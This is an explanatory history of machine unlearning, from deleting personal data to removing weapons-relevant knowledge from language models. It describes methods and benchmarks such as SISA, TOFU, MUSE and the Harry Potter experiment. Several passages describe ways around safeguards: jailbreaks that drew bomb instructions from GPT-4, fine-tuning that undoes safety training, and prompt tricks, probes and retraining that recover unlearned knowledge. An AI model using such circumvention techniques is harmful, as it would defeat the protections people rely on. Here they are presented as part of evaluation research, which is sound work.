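# How machine unlearning moved from deleting personal data to removing hazardous capabilities

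## What did machine unlearning mean before language models?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to undo the effect of particular training data on a machine-learning model. The problem began with personal data: a company deletes someone's records at their request but keeps using a model trained on them. Two computer scientists named the problem in 2015, and researchers worked on it in roughly that form for most of the next decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the name spread to language models (systems trained on very large collections of text to generate text), from which researchers wanted to remove copyrighted books and, soon afterwards, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. This later work adopted the earlier vocabulary and many of the earlier methods, but its aims differed.

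### Why deleting the records leaves the model as it was

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts by setting them to random values. The training program then runs the model on an example from the dataset and computes the training loss, a number that is larger the further the model's prediction is from the right answer. It shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually several times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, generally on a smaller and more specialised dataset. A developer releases a model with open weights by publishing the parameters, which lets anyone run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning by outsiders was a minor concern while companies kept their models private and handled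 deletion requests themselves, but it can defeat unlearning that is meant to keep knowledge away from those outsiders, because they can train the knowledge back in.

Training does not record which example changed which parameter, so a company cannot find and erase one record in a model as it could in a database. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave several reasons why nobody can simply reverse a record's contribution. Each update depends on all the updates before it, so a record from the first hour of training affects everything that follows. The program also draws its examples in random order, and two runs on identical data end with different parameters.

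### A right to be forgotten

In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the Google Spain case that people can ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their own name. Google had removed more than 170,000 links by that October and had received more than 250,000 requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. Deleting links from an index is easy. Liu (2024) pointed out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the right was workable wherever a provider stored people's data in a structured way, and that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind.

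The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 17 gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have often assumed that this right covers models trained on the data as well as the stored data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, described that reading as "still very much up for debate". They also thought that destroying a whole model at one person's request would probably stretch the article too far, since the model also depends on the data of thousands of other people. If the law did cover models, companies would need a way to remove one person's influence and keep the rest. Researchers began developing such methods while the legal question was still unsettled.

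### Cao and Yang's forgetting systems

In 2015, before the GDPR was adopted, Cao and Yang published the founding paper on machine unlearning, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They argued that a system should be able to forget a piece of data together with its "lineage", meaning everything the system had computed from it. They cited earlier attacks that had inferred private information from this kind of computed data. One used a book-cataloguing site's recommendations to infer six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. Another used a warfarin dosing model and some demographic information to infer patients' genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

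Privacy was only one of the two researchers' motives. An attacker may slip doctored files into a malware detector's training data, and the operator then needs the detector to forget them. The data may also simply be wrong. For example, a member of their laboratory lent a friend a laptop, the friend searched for a television quiz show, and news about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after the owner had deleted the search. Later histories, including Liu's, trace the field to Article 17, but that origin only partly fits this paper. The paper cites the 2014 ruling, yet three of its four test systems were malware or spam detectors. Nobody had yet published an attack on these three, so the researchers devised their own ways of polluting the training data.

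Cao and Yang measured success by comparison with a system retrained from scratch on the remaining data. Unlearning is complete if the two systems give the same prediction for every input, whether or not that prediction is correct. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. For example, a detector that judges a program by how often each of its features occurs in known malware needs to count how many training programs are malicious, how many contain a given feature, and how many meet both conditions. To forget a program, the operator subtracts one from each count that includes it and recalculates the probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took 987 milliseconds, while retraining took a day and two hours. The method saved almost no time on a PDF detector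 with only 65 training files.

Neural networks learn in steps that each depend on the last, rather than from a fixed set of counts. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang proposed removing the record and resuming training from the old parameters, which should need only a few more steps. Bourtoule and colleagues objected that this works only for models that need few training steps, and deep networks need a great many.

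### The retraining baseline

The field came to define unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. The forget set contains the examples given to an unlearning method to show what the model should lose. The retain set contains the examples used to preserve the model's other abilities, and in privacy research it is usually all the other training data. The retraining baseline is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and privacy research treats it as the ideal result.

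Because training is random, retraining without a record can produce many different models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore defined unlearning by comparing distributions of models. One distribution comes from repeatedly training on all the data and then unlearning the record, and the other from repeatedly training without the record. Unlearning succeeds when the two distributions are identical. Comparing the parameters of two particular models can't show whether it succeeded, since even two runs on the same data produce different parameters, and similar parameters don't prove that the distributions match.

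Exact unlearning produces a result with the same guarantee as the retraining baseline. Approximate unlearning changes the already trained model so that it resembles the baseline, and in practice often comes without proof. Bourtoule and colleagues wanted exact unlearning, so they narrowed the subject. They left out polluted training data, arguing that repairing a model's accuracy requires much less than proving a record's absence. Cao and Yang had treated unlearning as one technique with three uses, but it was now mainly a privacy problem.

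### Certified removal

Another group made the definition quantitative at about the same time. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, called a removal method certified if it satisfies

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(M(A(D), D, x) \in T)}{P(A(D \setminus x) \in T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every dataset *D*, every record *x* in it and every set *T* of possible models. Here *A* is the training algorithm and *M* the removal method. The top of the fraction is the probability that training on everything and then removing *x* yields a model in *T*. The bottom is the probability that training without *x* yields one. In words: whatever kind of model one looks for, removal must be about as likely to produce it as honest retraining. The number ε (epsilon) fixes what "about" means. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, which is exact unlearning.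 At 0.1 they may differ by roughly 10%, and at 1, the value in two of the paper's experiments, one may be up to 2.7 times the other.

The formula comes from differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the outcome much. A differentially private model meets the removal standard without any removal, but it is usually less accurate. Guo and colleagues wanted a method between differential privacy and full retraining.

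They also showed why getting close to the retrained parameters is not enough. For example, a simple model might have a weight that stays at exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. A method that shrinks this weight to a tiny non-zero value nearly matches the retrained model, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the record was there. Their method estimates what the parameters would have been without the record, using a single step of Newton's method, a standard technique for finding a minimum. To hide the remaining error, they add random noise to the loss during the original training. The errors add up with each removal, and when they exceed a preset limit, the provider has to retrain.

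On a million photographs of scenes, removing one record took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Supporting over 10,000 removals lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The proof holds only for linear models, whose loss has a single lowest point. Deep networks have many low points, and Guo and colleagues said their method did not support removal from them. In the photograph experiment, they used a deep network trained on other, public images and removed records only from a linear model on top of it.

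### SISA: paying for deletion in advance

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which changes how a provider trains a model from the start instead of trying to repair it afterward.

1. The provider splits the records into 10 shards of 10,000, with each record in one shard only.
2. It trains 10 separate models, one per shard, and passes nothing between them, so that a record can influence only one model.
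3. Within each shard it adds the data in slices, say 10 slices of 1,000. It trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and saves the parameters before bringing in each new slice.
4. When a query comes in, all 10 models make a prediction and the provider takes the majority vote.

When one person asks for deletion, the provider finds the shard that holds the record and retrains only that shard's model on its other 9,999 records. This takes about a tenth of the work of retraining on all 99,999 remaining records. The slices save a little more. If the record was in the seventh slice, training can restart from the parameters saved just before that slice was added. Averaged over the record's possible positions, ten slices cut the shard's retraining by about 30%, and no number of slices can cut it by more than a third. The other nine models never trained on the record,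 so the result is exact.

The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If the provider handles 30 deletions together, they will probably affect nearly every shard, and by the paper's formula the provider can expect to reprocess about 95,700 of 100,000 records. Bourtoule and colleagues found a speed-up only while the number of requests stayed below about three times the number of shards. They did not consider this a serious obstacle, because the rate of real requests in the data they cited was around one per million records.

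Accuracy was the larger concern, since each model learns from only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers. It lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on each. On ImageNet, a much harder set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the speed-up shrank to 1.36 times and top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the model's top five guesses) dropped by 19.45 points. In a further test, starting from a base model trained on public data sharply reduced the loss of accuracy.

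Guo and colleagues used the same workaround for their photographs, and it works only if nobody asks to delete any of the base model's training data. That is a reasonable condition for a hospital that adapts a public image model to its own scans. The workaround does not help when the unwanted material is in the base model's training data, as it usually is with language models.

### Membership inference and the 2023 challenge

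A provider that can't prove it has removed a record needs a test, and the natural one is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident and more accurate predictions on examples they trained on, so an attacker can guess membership from the model's confidence. If removal worked, the attack should do no better on the deleted record than it would against a model trained without it. Certified removal guarantees this within limits set by ε. With approximate methods it has to be measured, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, that unlearning can itself leak information, because the changes in a model's outputs may let an attacker infer things about the deleted data.

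Inspecting the parameters does not settle the matter either, because two different datasets can produce the same model. For example, removing one point from a perfectly straight line of points does not change the fitted line. As Liu explained, even exact unlearning may therefore be impossible to verify from the weights alone. Assurance comes from the procedure, and an outsider has to trust that the provider followed it.

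In 2023, most researchers still used "unlearning" to mean removing the influence of people's data from a trained model, as the field's first public contest shows. NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine-learning conferences, presented the contest as a response to the challenge of "allowing users to exercise their right to be forgotten". Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that it ran from 11 September to 30 November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. In the contest's scenario, a company has trained a model to estimate age from photographs of faces, and some of the people photographed ask the company to delete their data. Each team had to write a program that would erase the influence of those images in at most about a fifth of the time retraining takes.

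To score each entry, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 models retrained without the forget set, according to Liu. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, then tried many simple rules for using these numbers to tell the two groups of models apart. They kept the most successful rule, treating it as the strongest attacker they could practically test, and used its error rates to calculate an ε for that photograph. If the best rule does no better than chance, ε is zero. If it mistakes each group for the other one time in ten, ε is about 2.2, the natural logarithm of nine. The organisers combined these values into a forgetting score, and reduced it if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one on the remaining data or on new faces.

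Liu gave approximate results of 0.19 for the retrained models, 0.12 for the winning entry, and 0.06 for a simple baseline that reverses training on the forget set by raising the loss. The winning entry thus closed a little under half the gap between that baseline and retraining. Many leading teams added noise to the parameters, reset some of them, or fine-tuned the model on the retain set. All the results were on a small network, and none of the methods came with a guarantee.

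Triantafillou and colleagues mentioned safety violations and harmful data among the reasons to want unlearning in the introduction to their report, so the broader sense of the term already existed by 2024, but their score did not measure unlearning in that sense. An entry that made the model misjudge the age of every forgotten face would have scored badly, because a model retrained without those photographs can still estimate the ages of the people in them, much as it can for anyone else outside its training data.

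## How were language models made to forget books and people?

The organisers of the 2023 contest could retrain their small network 512 times to see how it behaves when it has never seen the deleted data, but nobody could do that with a language model. Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it collected from the web. This stage, called pretraining, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) for Meta's Llama 2 7B, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). No company could afford to repeat that for each person who asks for deletion. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) noted in *MUSE* that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to fulfil each request.

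### Why sharding did not help

SISA, Bourtoule and colleagues' method of splitting the data among separately trained models, reduces the computation needed for deletion, but not by enough. With the data split into ten shards, one deletion from a model like Llama 2 7B would still take about 18,000 GPU-hours, or up to a third less if the provider also slices the data. The provider would also have to run ten language models to answer every query.

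Sharding saves work only if the unwanted material sits in one or a few shards, and facts about a person or a book are usually spread over many documents. Forgetting one person mentioned in 30 documents would affect nearly every shard, just as 30 separate deletions do. The provider also has to find those documents, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) noted in *TOFU* how hard it is to establish what a collection of trillions of tokens contains. They also asked what it would mean to forget a former US president or a global pop star. They thought realistic requests would come from people who appear in only a few documents, such as someone with a single Wikipedia article, and were optimistic that a model could forget such a person without much damage to its other abilities.

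Deleting a document also may not remove its information from the model if other documents repeat it. Suppose a company removes an article that gives someone's home address and retrains the model without it. The model may still give out the address because another site in the training data also printed it. The company has met the standard of the retraining baseline, since the article no longer influences the model, but the person who complained presumably cared about the address.

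### Private strings

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, believed they were the first to make a language model forget a specific sequence of tokens. The right to be forgotten motivated their work. Language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training text word for word, and in 2021 the chatbot Iruda became the subject of a lawsuit after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Cleaning the text beforehand or training with differential privacy would have required retraining the model. Jang and colleagues instead reversed the usual training objective on the strings they wanted the model to forget, changing its parameters to make each correct next token less likely.

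They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an openly published model trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. The strings came from a public set of 15,000 passages from the Pile, each 200 tokens long, that earlier researchers had found fairly easy to extract from a model. Many were not private. They included software licences, patent text, a publisher's list of office addresses, and headers full of names from the emails of the energy company Enron.

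Jang and colleagues used two measures, extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy, to decide when a model had forgotten a string. For extraction likelihood, they cut the string at every possible point, gave the model the part before the cut and let it continue. They calculated the share of ten-token runs in the continuation that also occurred in the real remainder, then averaged over all the cuts. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from all the preceding ones. The string counted as forgotten once both measures were no higher than the model's average on 10,000 passages it had never seen. For the largest model, these thresholds were 5.53% and 34.02%. The second is high because much of language is predictable, so a model predicts about a third of the tokens correctly even in unfamiliar text.

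These are the averages over five random draws of 32 strings, before and after unlearning:

| Parameters | Extraction likelihood | Memorization accuracy | Accuracy on nine benchmarks | Dialogue score | Perplexity on unseen Pile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9% → 1.0% | 77.4% → 27.4% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 577.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6% → 1.9% | 92.2% → 30.4% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 |
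| 2.7 billion | 70.4% → 1.6% | 93.4% → 31.0% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

The method worked better on larger models, and it took between 3.5 and 4.3 million times less computation than training a replacement. Jang and colleagues reported "little to no" loss of general ability for the larger models, which fits the benchmark column. But perplexity, shown in the last column, rose by about 70% for the largest model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a higher value is worse. Jang and colleagues reported it in an appendix because they doubted that it was a suitable measure of general ability after unlearning.

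The damage depended on which text was erased and how much at once. Erasing eight strings of Enron email from the middle-sized model lowered its benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while erasing eight strings of patent text lowered it by 4.5. Erasing 128 strings together damaged models of every size, but erasing them in four successive batches of 32 caused almost no loss.

All this assumes that someone can supply the exact string. Both measurements also test only that string, so they cannot show whether the model would state the same fact in other words. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) also cites work by Carlini and colleagues which suggests that unlearning some data can weaken the privacy of the people whose data stays.

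### Harry Potter

A year later Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried to remove a whole series of novels from Llama 2 7B. They found that training in reverse did not work well for this. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. And if the model is nearly certain to name "Ron" or "Hermione" as Harry Potter's best friend, making "Ron" less likely for long enough only leads it to predict "Hermione". To give the model something else to predict, they estimated, for every token in the books, what a model that had not been trained on them would predict next. They called this the generic prediction.

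1. They trained the model further on the books (2.1 million tokens) and on a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting "reinforced model" leans towards Harry Potter even without a cue. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
2. They had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, go through passages of the books, list the expressions peculiar to them and suggest an ordinary substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The final dictionary had about 1,500 entries.
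3. They put the substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's next-token predictions for this altered version. They ran the reinforced model on the unaltered text.
4. They combined the two sets of predictions with the formula below and took the highest-scoring token at each position as the generic prediction.
5. They fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered books, with the generic predictions as the right answers. About 150 training steps were enough.

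The formula is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each *v* is a list of scores, one for every token that could come next. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only the tokens whose scores the extra training raised. The constant α sets how far it lowers them, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5. For example, if the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "his" at 8, and the reinforced model scores them at 12 and 8, then "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, "his" stays at 8, and "his" becomes the new right answer.

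The formula alone fails in some sentences. Further training on the books may raise the score of "Hermione" and lower that of "Ron", in which case the formula leaves "Ron" unchanged and still on top. Or the original model may already score a name so highly that more training barely changes it. Substituting the names helps in both cases, because the original model is then given a story about Tom and Jon with nothing to suggest Hogwarts. But the model would then learn to complete "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon", so Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the training loss. They wanted to remove the model's link between Harry Potter and magic, and explained that simply renaming Harry inside the model would not do this, because a user could swap the names in the question and swap them back in the answer.

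The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour according to their summary, but two according to their fuller account, which gives half an hour on four GPUs. To measure the result, they wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 grade how much knowledge of the books each completion showed. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 22% to zero. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director whose best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

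The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and completed a sentence about wizards' insults with "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich considered this Wikipedia-level knowledge that someone could have without reading the books. They published the model so that others could look for more traces of the books, and they warned that the method might do worse on non-fiction and textbooks, which contain fewer distinctive names and more ideas.

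Eldan and Russinovich said they aimed to imitate retraining without the books, but a model retrained that way would still know who Harry Potter is, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. The "British actor" answer therefore reflects more forgetting than retraining would cause. They recognised that their method could erase more than the target, and assumed that a developer could easily restore the other lost knowledge by training the model on related content.

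### What the model still held

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, took up the invitation and reran the familiarity test on the published model. It scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original Llama 2, a large drop but smaller than the 98% that Eldan and Russinovich had measured. The unlearning was also fairly robust to attempts to recover the knowledge. Prompts modelled on known tricks, such as one in which the user's grandmother used to read the books aloud, raised the score modestly. Supplying the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the plot raised it too. Instructing the original model to act ignorant, in one case to hide its knowledge from copyright lawyers, reduced familiarity less than the unlearning had.

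Lynch and colleagues got a different result when they stopped measuring familiarity. A completion scores highly on familiarity only if it contains names and details from the books, which the method had trained the model to avoid, so they wrote a quiz of 1,239 trivia questions. When the model only had to choose between two answers, most of the gap between it and the original disappeared. On questions that called for a short written answer, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. On the easier questions, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. Much of the knowledge was still in the parameters, and the fine-tuning had mainly changed what the model wrote.

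A little further training brought much of the unlearned Harry Potter material back into the model's output. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, taken from the first three books, the unlearned model scored close to the original model's score before fine-tuning. The unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity with four of the five related subjects that Lynch and colleagues tested, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

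Researchers disagreed about whether prompts in other languages could recover the forgotten knowledge. Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian and found that the unlearned model still did much worse than the original, although the original did so poorly in both languages that the comparison means little. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian drew out Harry Potter facts "very easily", and prints answers that correctly identify Dumbledore and Snape. These few selected examples prove that the model can still reveal the knowledge, but don't show how often it does. Another re-examination of the model, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported".

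None of these tests could show how much knowledge should have remained, because that would have required comparison with a Llama 2 pretrained without the novels, which nobody had.

### TOFU: authors who never existed

Maini and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, invented people for a model to forget. Their dataset, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. In a trial version, GPT-4 had little guidance and produced 50 authors who were mostly born between 1970 and 1980 and wrote books with words like "whispers", "echoes" and "tides" in the title. Such patterns come from GPT-4's training text and could have made the authors guessable, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took the words for the titles from a catalogue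 of real books.

No existing model could have learned about these authors in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 questions, which raised the overlap between Llama's answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98. They could also fine-tune another copy of the same base model on every author except the ones to be forgotten. This "retain model" is a true retraining baseline because the information could only have entered through fine-tuning, and an ordinary laboratory can train it. The setup is less realistic, since a real person's data is usually mixed into the pretraining text. Maini and colleagues acknowledged that they had given up this realism for control.

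A method has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the invented authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people, and the computation it uses may grow only in proportion to the number of examples to forget. The benchmark then tests the model on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general world facts to measure how far the damage spreads. Forget quality, the score for forgetting itself, is the result of a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the retain model rate true and false answers differently. A score below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the two models.

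Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and all of them failed. One raises the loss on the forget set. Two others do the same while also training on the retain set or holding the model's predictions there steady. The fourth teaches the model to reply with some version of "I don't know". With two authors to forget, the models stayed usable, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi, and doubling the length of the unlearning did not get Phi past 0.05. With 10 or 20 authors, some runs scored well on forgetting but ruined the model. Asked about the future plans of an invented author called Raven Marais, one model replied with a series title followed by "running running running". A model that produces gibberish can even earn a high forget quality undeservedly, because it gives true and false answers equally low probability. Maini and colleagues therefore insisted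 on reading the score together with the model's remaining abilities.

In one run meant to make a model forget ten invented authors, its accuracy fell steeply on the other invented authors and less on real authors, while its general knowledge hardly changed. Related knowledge in the model seems to be entangled, so trying to erase one biography also weakens similar ones.

Scores on TOFU soon improved. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, published in June 2024, reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for its own method on the two-author task. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. The benchmark's designers said they built it around the privacy of individuals. They knew that other researchers used "unlearning" for making a model drop bad behaviour, but they treated that as part of alignment (making AI systems act in accordance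 with human values) and left it out.

### MUSE: what owners and deployers want

Lee and colleagues went back to real text, using two collections. One consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, divided at random into articles to forget and articles to keep. In the other, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the fan-written encyclopedia about them, so it should still be able to say which spell opens a door. The earlier Harry Potter experiment had blurred this distinction between the novels and facts about them.

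MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) has six criteria for unlearning. Three cover the concerns of the data's owner, such as an author or a patient, and three cover those of the deployer, the company that runs the model.

| Who wants it | Criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No verbatim copying | Give the model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the original |
| Owner | No knowledge of the content | Ask questions that GPT-4 wrote from the text |
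| Owner | No privacy leakage | Run a membership inference attack and compare its success with the same attack on a retrained model |
| Deployer | Other abilities intact | Ask questions about the retain set |
| Deployer | Scale | Repeat the tests with larger forget sets |
| Deployer | Repeated requests | Unlearn several sets in succession and track the results |

The owner's three wishes can conflict. If a hospital unlearns a patient's record from a diagnostic model but an outsider can still detect that the record was in the training data, the outsider learns that the patient probably had the disease. Too little unlearning leaves the record more likely under the model than unseen text, but too much makes it abnormally unlikely, which also reveals that it was in the training data. The stopping rule of Jang and colleagues allowed too much unlearning because it accepted any score below the average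 for unseen text, however far below. Their largest model ended with an extraction likelihood of 1.6%, compared with an average of 5.5% for unseen text.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most reduced both copying and knowledge of the content to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. The methods that best removed the text and its content also sharply reduced the model's other abilities, and they worked poorly with larger forget sets and successive requests. Jang and colleagues had found that successive batches did almost no harm, but their four batches totaled only about 25,600 tokens, compared with 800,000 for the news articles in MUSE. Lee and colleagues judged that the methods then available were not ready for deployment.

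## When and why did weapons-relevant knowledge become a target?

Maini and colleagues left bad behaviour out of TOFU, but other researchers had used "unlearning" to mean removing it since at least 2022, at first for problems such as toxic language and repetitive prose. Weapons-relevant knowledge became a target about two years later. Even earlier, some AI safety researchers had proposed making models forget dangerous abilities, but only as an idea.

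### Forgetting habits and abilities, 2021–2022

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made an early version of that suggestion in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda for machine learning (ML) safety. They worried about abilities that appear in a model without anyone planning them, and that developers sometimes discover only after release. A future model might, for example, make it easy to get instructions for building bombs. They wrote that developers must prevent or remove such an ability once they know of it, and that researchers could find ways to "teach ML systems how to forget" it, but they did not propose a method. Hendrycks later helped lead the project that produced WMDP, a benchmark for testing whether a model has lost weapons-relevant knowledge.

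Meanwhile, researchers also began using the word "unlearning" for training models out of bad habits. *Quark: Controllable Text Generation with Reinforced Unlearning* (May 2022) presents a way to do this for faults such as toxicity and repetition. In one example, the original model continues a text about a military officer by having the officer become a lieutenant colonel in 1951 and again every year up to 1963. After the training, the model has the officer become a major general just once. Deleting a record could not produce this result, because the habit does not come from any particular document.

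In December 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, reduced toxic language in OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. They trained a copy of the model on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting change in each parameter from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on ordinary text. Raising the loss on the toxic comments, as Jang and colleagues did with private strings, also reduced toxicity, but it damaged the model's handling of ordinary text too much.

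Ilharco and colleagues tried the same subtraction on image models to make them forget whole tasks, such as telling types of car apart or reading handwritten digits. Accuracy on eight tasks dropped by an average of 45.8 percentage points, with little loss on ImageNet. So by 2022 researchers were already trying to erase entire abilities, though not dangerous ones.

### One method for several kinds of unwanted output

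In October 2023, the same month as the Harry Potter experiment, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) brought the older and newer uses of "unlearning" under one definition, "forgetting undesirable misbehaviors". Yao, Xu and Liu, who worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, listed five uses: removing harmful answers, erasing copyrighted text, reducing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deleting the data of users who withdraw consent, and keeping up with changes in content policy. They thought all five came down to one technical question, how to remove the effect of training samples quickly. Their experiments covered harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations.

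But the goal they set did not match that question. Their forget set pairs prompts with bad answers, and the pairs need not come from the model's training data, because they only represent a general concept such as harmfulness. Unlearning succeeds if the model answers these prompts, and similar ones it has not seen, very differently from the bad answers, while its answers to ordinary prompts stay the same. Yao and colleagues emphasised that this differs from the traditional goal of matching the retraining baseline. A model can meet their goal through suppression, which makes it less likely to output certain content even if its parameters still encode it, whereas matching the baseline requires removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the parameters.

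Yao and colleagues used unlearning mainly to reduce cost. Developers commonly teach models to behave with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which depends on examples of good answers that people often have to write. Bad answers are cheaper to collect, because users and testers report them. Yao and colleagues argued that a company with a small budget should stop the bad answers first, even if the model then replies with nonsense instead of a polite refusal. They reported better alignment than RLHF for 2% of the computing time, but their standard accepted nonsense as a reply to a harmful question.

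Their early trials did produce a lot of nonsense. They started by only raising the loss on harmful examples in a small model. After about 200 batches the loss had passed 60, compared with about 11 for random guessing, but the model was still giving harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches it replied to harmful prompts with blank space. In a failed run of the same length, it also answered an ordinary question about which language all people in Europe speak by repeating "Answer:". A high loss on the forget set was therefore a poor sign of whether the model's behaviour had changed, and they also needed ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities.

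This work hardly mentions weapons. The sample prompts ask for insults, or whether anyone will find a body in a dumpster, and the paper's example of a dangerous completion is a single word such as "gun" or "poison". Such answers require no expertise, so the experiments could not show whether a model had lost knowledge useful for building a biological weapon.

### Casper's "bioterror-scoped" model

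Two months later, on 5 December 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper used that kind of knowledge as his main example in a research agenda, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023). He published it on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI alignment. A safely scoped large language model (LLM) has the knowledge its users need and no more.

Casper began with the weaknesses of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers kept finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore this training, and one team had gotten GPT-4 to give instructions for making a bomb. Fine-tuning could also undo the training, in one case with only ten examples. Casper concluded that the harmful abilities were still in the model, and that safety training had put only a thin wrapper around them. A jailbreak could not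 bring out knowledge that the model didn't have.

He then described what he would want from a "bioterror-scoped" model. It should fail a test on making new pathogens, including in languages with little training data. It should still fail if an attacker uses a jailbreak, fine-tunes it on a small amount of dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful uses), or shows it related papers in the prompt. A probe trained on its internal activations should be unable to tell whether a procedure for making a bioweapon would work. The model should also be safer than an ordinary one merely told to pretend ignorance. But it should remain a helpful general assistant and pass the American high-school Advanced Placement biology exam.

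These demands are much stricter than the tests that Eldan and Russinovich had run on their Harry Potter model. They are looser than those of privacy researchers in one way, since Casper did not require the model to match the retraining baseline. He described machine unlearning as a long-standing idea and a major focus of privacy research, but he doubted that its methods would be enough. Jang and colleagues, Eldan and Russinovich, and Yao and colleagues had all relied on fine-tuning, which Casper expected to leave unwanted knowledge in place for the same reasons that safety training did.

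A commenter on the post asked whether a benchmark of fictional knowledge, such as Harry Potter or Pokémon, would be enough to drive progress. Fictional worlds have clear boundaries and are usually harmless. The reply was that unlearning for safety would probably involve "subjects of expertise like biotech", and that a benchmark should reveal whether a method erases mathematics and physics along with biotechnology. Casper thanked Anjali Gopal, among others, for discussions about the post. Gopal was a co-author of WMDP, which appeared three months later and tests expert knowledge of this kind.

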